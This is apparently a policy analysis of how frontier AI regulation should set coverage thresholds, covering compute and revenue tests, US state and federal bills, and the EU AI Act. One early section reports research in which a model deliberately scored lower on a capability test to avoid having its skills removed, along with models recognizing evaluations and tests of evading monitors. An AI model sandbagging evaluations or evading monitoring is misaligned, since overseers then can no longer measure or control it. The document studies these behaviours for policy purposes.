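Lighter consequences for a high score would probably do more good than heavier penalties. If a high score triggered better security and a prompt visit from an evaluator instead of a halt, developers would have much less reason to avoid one.

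### Models that recognize tests

An honest developer can get a misleading result if the model notices that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one example of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have identified the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for chance. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit. This figure is best read as a minimum, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

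Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it. Pachocki, quoted in David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), expects awareness of evaluations and training to increase further as loss falls.

A model that recognizes a capability test undermines it only if it deliberately does badly. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documents about an arithmetic test it was going to take. It scored 99 percent when given a reason to do well, but 34 percent when it read that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50 percent.

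The researchers set up that situation artificially, so the result does not show how often it would happen in practice. But the setup is uncomfortably similar to the situation a law with a published threshold would create. If a statute makes developers stop training at 80 percent, future models' training data will probably include descriptions of it. An evaluator can counter this by training the model briefly on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back, and by comparing its test results with its performance in ordinary work.

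### Anthropic's proposal of December 2026

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based partly on pretraining loss, that they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan's December article is Anthropic's reply. Both propose standards for companies to adopt rather than a license, but a regulator would also have to choose what to measure.

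凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also argues that a company could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Manheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, and the second looks much better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies. The third party would also have to measure loss per character, or per another unit that doesn't depend on how each model splits the text.

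Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures:

- **Overall capability after all training**, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **Ability to evade monitoring**, from direct tests of whether a model can get past the systems that watch it.
- **Acceleration of AI research**, meaning how much AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Embedded outside auditors would verify the results.

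The index could solve much of the problem with saturated tests. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. If a is 0.1, a model 30 points above the difficulty scores 95 percent and one 40 points above scores 98 percent, so the test barely separates them. On a benchmark 35 points harder, the same two models score 38 and 62 percent. A law could therefore set its threshold on the index and let the agency replace old tests with harder ones.

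A fixed index score would still go out of date. A threshold of 140 set in May 2024, 13 points above GPT-4o's score, would have covered o1 by the end of that year. The index is more useful for setting a relative threshold, such as one that covers every model within ten points of the best.

A general index can also hide a specialized ability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that was barely ahead on the general index but scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The index alone would have made this model look like a small update, which is a strong argument for Kaplan's separate measure of research acceleration.

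That measure depends on the company as much as on the model. The same model may speed up research greatly at a laboratory with thousands of spare chips and hardly at all at a university. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tracks how much research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. A regulator could require such figures from every large developer, but would have to define them so that companies counted the same things.

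Tests of whether a model can evade a monitor have a similar complication, because the result depends on the monitor. If a company improves its monitor, the model's score falls even though the model hasn't changed. The test is therefore good for judging whether a licensed company's safeguards are adequate, but poor for deciding who needs a license.

Loss remains useful during training, when the other measures are not ready. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper one. A regulator could therefore bring a model under the rules as soon as its loss falls below a set level, before reinforcement learning begins. It should not exempt a model because its loss is high, since o3 would easily have qualified for that exemption.

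## Coverage tests that combine a model threshold with the size of the firm

American legislators have mostly kept compute thresholds, despite their faults, and added a second condition based on the developer's revenue, its spending on AI or the cost of a single model.

If the law joins the two conditions with "and", it covers only a developer that meets both. This exempts a small company that once rented many chips, as well as a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a modest model for predicting sales. If the law uses "or", either condition is enough. A rich laboratory can't escape by keeping every training run just below the compute threshold, but the law also covers more companies that no one is worried about.

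Suppose legislators want to cover 5 dangerous developers and leave 500 others alone. Suppose also that a compute test and a size test each miss 20 percent of the dangerous developers and wrongly cover 10 percent of the others. If the errors are unrelated, covering only developers that meet both tests catches 64 percent of the dangerous ones, or about three, and wrongly covers five others. Covering developers that meet either test catches 96 percent, or nearly all five, but wrongly covers 95 others. In practice the difference between the two approaches is smaller, because companies that train large models usually have a lot of money. Still, either 95 needless license applications or two unlicensed dangerous developers would be a serious problem.

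### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort the possible thresholds into four kinds:

- **Developer-level** thresholds depend on the company, for instance its number of employees. American workplace rules partly exempt employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping injury logs.
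- **Cost-level** thresholds depend on what went into the model, usually compute or money.
- **Model-level** thresholds depend on what the model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws.
- **Impact-level** thresholds depend on how widely people use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

They advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A headcount or revenue threshold makes sense for protecting start-ups, and a test of dangerous abilities makes sense for preventing misuse. Legislators then have to consider when a developer can know the result of a test, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. For instance, a developer can't know how many users a model has until after release.

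Without outside checking, companies may decide that a law doesn't apply to them. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to the companies, where "null compliance" was widespread.

No single measure does well on all these points, which is the main reason for combining them. Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues think compute may work best as a first filter, and they advise against using it alone. They are also wary of ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by head count. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

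This last objection applies to a size test used alone or joined to another test with "or". If the law also requires a very large training run, it doesn't cover the huge company. The DeepSeek objection is harder to answer, because adding a condition with "and" can't extend the law to a developer that the first condition missed.

### SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill

SB 1047 is the best-known early example of a combined test, though both of its conditions concerned the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them as training compute above 10^26 FLOP and a compute cost of at least $100 million.

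At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the cost condition would not exclude any model above the compute threshold. If the price fell to $1, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. The amount of compute needed for coverage would therefore rise as computing got cheaper. That would have eased Orrick's worry that ordinary models would gradually cross the threshold, but it would also have exempted more capable models.

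In his veto message, Newsom warned that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by targeting only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

The bill had a second route to coverage, for fine-tuned models that cost at least $10 million in compute. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had one for distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Under both bills, meeting all the conditions of either route was enough for coverage. CSIS thinks New York's legislators added distillation because of DeepSeek-R1 and dropped it because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. That seems right, because a law that names one training technique encourages developers to use a different one.

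### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly identical definitions in their transparency laws, and a licensing law could easily use the same wording.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

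SB 53 covers developers that meet its compute threshold, and revenue only determines how heavy their duties are, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers that meet both conditions. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish a high-level transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. A large developer, which also meets the revenue condition, must in addition publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

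California's legislators evidently knew that this would leave a gap. They wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the $500 million revenue test replaced a compute-based definition of large developers.

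Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year. Under the act, only large developers must have these audits, starting in 2028.

The New York and Illinois laws also require large developers to register. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, contacts and major owners. This is registration rather than licensing because neither law sets a safety standard that the developer must meet before filing. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000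 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of a large developer's revenue, though other penalties may also apply.

### The federal texts and ARI's blueprint

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that its main duties would apply to large frontier developers, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. A company with a very large model but little revenue could therefore avoid even the lighter duties it would have in California.

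Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which relies much more on spending. Under the House text, any developer that has trained or started to train a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. The totals include affiliates and are recalculated every month.

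The revenue conditions are a weakness in this bill. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold only $4 billion of services would not count as very large, so it would avoid the continuing outside verification that the bill requires of the biggest developers. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not even count as large. Investors have funded AI research for years before a product exists, and an unreleased model can still be stolen or escape its developer's control.

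ARI's August 2026 blueprint would cover a developer that has trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue condition. ARI wants to limit coverage to a handful of well-resourced developers because it thinks the most serious risks are concentrated there.

At $2 per chip-hour, the spending condition would exempt almost no one who trained a 10^26 FLOP model within the past year. It would mainly exempt developers that had stopped large-scale training. But ARI also wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly. If the regulator lowered it to 10^25 FLOP, a run at the threshold would cost about $14 million, and the spending condition would start to exempt small companies.

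### Four invented developers

The four developers below show how the tests differ. The laboratory and the start-up spend the same amounts as in the earlier comparison of spending triggers. The fine-tuning firm is a large software company that adapts the foreign laboratory's model for its customers.

| | Dominant laboratory | Efficient start-up | Foreign open-weight laboratory | Fine-tuning firm |
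|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP, on another company's model |
| Compute cost of that run | $420 million | $56 million | $168 million | $140,000 |
| Revenue last year | $12 billion | $60 million | $200 million, including $5 million from the US | $3 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $19 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $90 million |
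| Training compute bought in the past year | $3 billion | $200 million | $250 million | $10 million |

The next table applies each test to them. It also includes Michigan's HB 4668, which CSIS describes as measuring both conditions in money.

| Text and status | Test | Dominant laboratory | Start-up | Foreign laboratory | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Model above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million | Covered | Escapes | Covered | Escapes |
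| SB 53 (in force), RAISE and SB 315 (both enacted) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Heavier duties | Escapes | Lighter duties | Escapes |
| HB 4668 (Michigan bill) | Model that cost over $5 million in compute, and over $100 million for all models in 12 months | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Main duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Main duties | Escapes | Escapes main duties | Escapes |
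| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Very large developer | Escapes | Large developer | Escapes |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Model of at least 10^26 FLOP, and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Covered | Escapes | Covered | Escapes |

**The dominant laboratory** is covered in every row, but in most only because it has trained one very large model. If it kept every run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would escape every test that requires 10^26, and its $12 billion in revenue would make no difference. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models showed that this is a realistic possibility. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). The laboratory would still be covered under the Michigan bill, which has no FLOP threshold.

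**The start-up** escapes nearly every test because its model took only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It meets the spending conditions in the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, so its size isn't what exempts it from those two. The Michigan bill covers the start-up, but the bill would also cover a company that spent the same money on a much less capable model.

**The foreign laboratory** gains nothing from its low American revenue, because the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act count a developer's gross revenue without limiting it to sales in the state or the country. They also count affiliates' revenue, so the laboratory would face the heavier state duties if it belonged to an internet company with $10 billion in sales. On its own, its revenue is below $500 million, partly because it gives its models away. The FRONTIER Act's spending test works better for such a laboratory, since publishing a model's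 weights doesn't reduce the cost of training it.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. But a state might not be able to collect a fine from a developer that keeps almost none of its money in the United States.

**The fine-tuning firm** falls outside every test because it has never done a large training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York.

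The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are less clear. Like the other state laws, they add fine-tuning to the compute of the original run, so the firm's adapted model is itself above 10^26. They omit the wording that avoids this problem in the California and New York laws, which refer to the computing power "the person has used" or intends to use. A court would probably reach the same result without those words, but in a licensing law the ambiguity could mean that a company needed permission for $140,000 of fine-tuning.

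Exempting the firm is sensible if it is training the model to handle invoices. But if the firm removes the model's safeguards, neither company has the heavier state duties, because the firm has no duties and the foreign laboratory has only the lighter ones.

### Closing the gaps

Lowering the compute threshold while keeping a size condition may be enough to cover the start-up and the cautious laboratory. A test of 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would cover both, as well as the foreign laboratory, but not the fine-tuning firm. Anthropic's case for a 10^25 threshold for large developers follows similar logic. A low threshold is much easier to accept if it can't affect a small company, which is probably the best argument for requiring both conditions.

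An "or" test of 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in spending would cover the same three developers. But the FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI, so the test would also cover a carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software. This broad definition does little harm when a developer must also train a frontier model to be covered. An "or" test would need a narrower definition, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's, which counts only research on general-purpose models. Revenue would be a worse measure than spending in an "or" test, because a $500 million threshold would cover the fine-tuning firm and thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

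Neither version would cover a small company that copied a dangerous capability for $20 million. Only a test of the model itself would do that, and capabilities are difficult to measure in time.

### Using these definitions for a license

A licensing law that copied the state definitions would need a few changes. Under all three state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training its first frontier model. That is early enough for a report due at release, but a license requirement would have to apply to anyone planning to train such a model.

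One advantage of using revenue from the previous calendar year is that a company knows the figure before the new year's training begins. But AI companies can grow very quickly, and a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large under the state laws until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation would reflect the change much sooner, though a company could then cross a threshold in the middle of a training run. A licensing law would have to either let the company finish the run under supervision or require it to apply for a license as soon as its budget showed that it would cross the threshold.

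Legislators would also have to decide which tier needs the license. If every developer above 10^26 FLOP needed one, the foreign laboratory would have to apply, and so would a newcomer with one large model and hardly any customers. If only large developers needed one, a company with $450 million in revenue could train the most powerful model in the world without a license. For a license meant to prevent catastrophes, spending on AI is a better dividing line than revenue because it better indicates what a company can build.

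## Presumptions, case-by-case designation and the updating of thresholds

The American frontier laws use fixed rules, such as whether a developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so no official has to decide which developers are covered. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, combines a fixed threshold with official judgment. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning the law treats the model as covered unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A licensing law could use the same procedure to decide who has to apply.

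### Crossing the line in the EU

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute figure is only evidence of such capabilities. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

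The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the law as amended up to July 2026, sets out the procedure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in much of the detail. For a developer planning a model of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it works like this:

1. **Estimate.** The developer estimates the model's total training compute before the first large run begins.
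2. **Notify.** It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If it approves the plan on March 1, it has until March 15, perhaps months before the model exists. The notice gives the compute figure and explains how the developer estimated it.
3. **Argue.** The developer can include arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. Its evidence may include benchmark scores, or forecasts of them, and details of the model's design and training data.
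4. **Comply in the meantime.** Filing these arguments doesn't suspend the developer's duties.
5. **Receive a decision.** If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it first sends a draft decision and lets the developer see the file and respond. It must give reasons either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer of its decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A developer whose arguments are rejected can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

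A developer can't get an exemption by promising good safeguards. The Commission considers that a capable model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer has to keep managing. This seems right, since safeguards can fail. But it means that a capable model stays covered even if it refuses every dangerous request, while a weak model with no safeguards may get an exemption.

The developer has to present its case along with the notice, when it may have only benchmark forecasts. These are unreliable, so the Commission has good reason to be skeptical of them. A developer can keep training under the AI Act while it waits for an answer, but it might have to stop under a licensing law, which would therefore need to set a deadline for the regulator.

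### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is
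- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The reach criterion has its own presumption, which applies once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The power to designate models case by case could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was highly capable for its time but fell well below the compute threshold.

The developer of a designated model takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the designation. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold without its developer reporting it, but then the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. The developer may therefore already have broken several rules, and it can also be fined for failing to report.

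Six months after a designation based on the Annex XIII criteria, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. Advances in other models may count as new reasons, because the guidelines say that "most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability. For example, a model designated in January 2027 may no longer be among the most advanced by 2028.

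Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated individually. A model covered because it crossed the compute threshold apparently stays covered as it ages, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

No designation or successful rebuttal has been publicly confirmed, which isn't very surprising because the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that its AI Office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If those fail, it can demand access to a model, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or ask it to withdraw the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office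 sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Who has to prove it

A presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who therefore loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt isn't enough.

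The table below uses three invented models to show how much this matters. Its second column gives an honest expert's estimate of the chance that each model really is among the most advanced.

| Model | Chance it is among the most advanced | Fixed rule at 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Pure designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Covered | Covered, because the developer can't prove its case | Not covered, because the regulator can't prove its case |
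| B: 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 70% | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if the regulator notices it |
| C: 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5% | Covered | Exempt, if the developer argues its case | Not covered |

The evidence about model A is the same in every column, so the outcome depends only on who has to persuade whom. A fixed rule does not use the evidence and misclassifies models B and C. The EU's combination of presumption and designation could classify both correctly, but officials would have to make two decisions that a fixed rule avoids.

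A presumption also gives a developer that needs an exemption good reason to share its test results with officials, who know less about the model than it does. Under purely case-by-case designation, the developer does better by saying as little as possible, and the regulator has to find the evidence itself.

The drawback is that a rich company can afford much better evidence than a poor one. This would be especially unfair if a small developer had to prove that its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, since no set of tests can rule that out. The EU only requires the developer to show that its model is well behind the best ones, which it can do with ordinary benchmarks.

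### Two kinds of mistake

A coverage test can include a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Including a harmless model burdens the developer with paperwork and delay, makes its customers wait longer for the product, and takes up officials' time. When the test misses a dangerous model, the harm falls mostly on people with no connection to the developer. A court may order the developer to compensate them, but no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

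Suppose that needlessly covering a harmless model costs C, that missing a dangerous one costs L, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Covering the model makes sense if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose missing a dangerous model would cause a loss of $500 million. If coverage only requires filing reports, at a cost of $1 million, the regulator should cover any model with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If coverage requires waiting months for a license, at a cost of $50 million, the chance has to be above 9 percent. A model with a 5 percent chance should therefore have to report but shouldn't need a license. No regulator will know these figures precisely, and for the worst dangers the loss could be far larger, which would justify licensing at a much lower chance. Still, legislators who borrow the EU's presumption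 for a licensing law should remember that the EU designed it for lighter duties.

Regulators also hear much more about companies they wrongly cover than about models they miss. The companies know they are covered and can hire lawyers to complain, while the people a missed model will harm don't know to object. The EU's scientific panel partly corrects this, because its members can raise an alert about a model that no one has reported.

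### Keeping the threshold current

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold to suit newer and larger models, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Anthropic, by contrast, wants a lower American threshold.

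Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones, while a threshold meant to cover a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold. If both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, after two years the first should be 1.6 × 10^26 and the second 2.8 × 10^23, a factor of almost 600 apart. The legislature therefore has to state its aim before anyone can update the threshold sensibly.

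It also has to decide who makes the change:

| Method | Example and status | Who makes the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in the statute | SB 53's 10^26 FLOP (in force) | The legislature | It may not find the time |
| Advice to the legislature | SB 53 (in force); Senate bill of December 2024 (lapsed) | The legislature, after hearing from officials | It can ignore the advice |
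| Agency rulemaking | Final text of SB 1047 (vetoed) | An agency | Procedure and lawsuits |
| Scheduled review with power to act | Center for AI Policy draft (proposal) | An agency, every year | Same as for rulemaking |
| Delegated act | EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission can put it off |
| Automatic formula | May 2024 text of SB 1047 (superseded) | No one | The formula may be wrong |

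Legislatures can act quickly when they face a deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late and the rules for those systems were about to take effect. A threshold that slowly goes out of date creates no such deadline. The amendment did not change the Article 52 procedure.

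Regular advice at least prompts lawmakers to consider updates. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have required the Commerce Department to send Congress recommendations at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Two years is a long gap when algorithms improve so quickly, and Congress would still have to pass a bill to act on the recommendations.

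Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, a new agency would review the thresholds for high-concern systems by September 1 each year and would itself fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz objects that the agency should also have to ask whether each threshold is still necessary, since an outdated one might cover models that no longer worry anyone. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite bias, toward covering fewer models, because officials could only raise its thresholds. Neither bias seems wise when no one knows which way the thresholds will need to move.

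The EU can update its thresholds through delegated acts, which are binding rules that the Commission adopts to adjust parts of a law. A delegated act can change the compute figure, add benchmarks and other indicators, and rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. This is probably the best arrangement now in force, since the Commission could replace compute with a better measure without a new law, but it helps only if the Commission uses it.

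### Thresholds that update themselves

An automatic formula can update a threshold without anyone having to act. Under American merger law, companies must notify the government of deals above a certain size, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and linked to the size of the economy. By 2025 the threshold had risen to $126.4 million without another vote. This works because the government publishes reliable figures for the size of the economy. No equivalent exists for AI, where estimates of yearly improvement in efficiency vary widely.

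The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used a performance-based formula. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis by Bullock and colleagues, it would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As algorithms improved, the formula would have automatically covered models trained with less compute. But the best models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that no one had built.

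After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators replaced this test with the cost condition. They also assigned a state agency to set the compute threshold from 2027. If the agency missed that date, the existing threshold would apply until it set a new one.

A better default might be a threshold that falls automatically. For example, a law meant to cover a fixed level of danger could cut its compute threshold to a third every year unless the agency published evidence for a different figure. Threefold is at the low end of the usual estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, so the threshold would probably still be too high after a few years, but by less than if it had never changed. Companies that disliked the cut would have a reason to give the agency better data.

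Bullock and colleagues also discuss basing coverage on how familiar regulators are with a model. American chemicals law works roughly this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already in use, and a company needs clearance to manufacture anything that isn't on it. An AI agency could drop a model from the frontier category once it understood the model well. This approach suits unknown dangers, but a model known to be dangerous shouldn't lose its safeguards because regulators have become familiar with it.

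Updating the number also fails if the measure itself becomes obsolete. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues judge that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. Training compute may be becoming obsolete as a measure as well, so whoever updates the threshold needs the power to change what it measures.

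### What Congress can leave to an agency

In the United States, Congress would have to grant that power within the limits of the nondelegation doctrine, which bars it from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. In practice, Congress only has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices have wanted a stricter test, but in June 2025 the Court kept the existing one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Bullock and colleagues note that courts expect more guidance when an agency has more power, so a licensing law for a major industry should explain which dangers its definition is meant to cover.

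For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to defer to any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and an agency's interpretation now prevails only if the court finds it persuasive.

Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the judges would choose the definition they thought fitted the law better. If a licensing law said only "frontier model" without spelling out the details, a developer could bring the same sort of case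 about a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly telling the agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. But it has to give the agency enough room to do so. The final text of SB 1047, a state bill, let the agency change only the compute figures. A federal agency with similar powers could lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, but it probably couldn't start covering models based on their test results or inference compute.

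A vague grant of power is also risky because, under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a rule on power plant emissions. Bullock and colleagues imagine a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions". In their scenario, a new type of AI appears ten years later that needs very little training compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. A skeptical court might decide that Congress never clearly approved the expansion.

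Ten years looks generous, given that OpenAI's first reasoning model came out less than 11 months after President Biden's order set its compute threshold. It is probably safest for Congress to name the alternatives itself, by authorizing the agency to use training compute, inference compute, spending, test results or any combination that best identifies models with specified dangerous abilities.

### How long a new rule takes

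Even with clear authority, a federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. The rule then takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. Bullock and colleagues estimate that getting from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of an important rule typically adds several months.

Suppose a fairly quick rule takes 12 months, White House review adds three and the waiting period two, for a total of 17 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when the agency proposed it would be about 13 times too high when the rule takes effect. Even with a threefold yearly decline, it would be almost five times too high. The agency should therefore set the threshold for the date the rule takes effect.

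Developers release models much faster than agencies make rules. Between February and November 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If an agency had proposed a rule when 3.7 Sonnet appeared, and the process had taken 17 months, the rule would have taken effect in July 2026, a month after the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two far more capable models.

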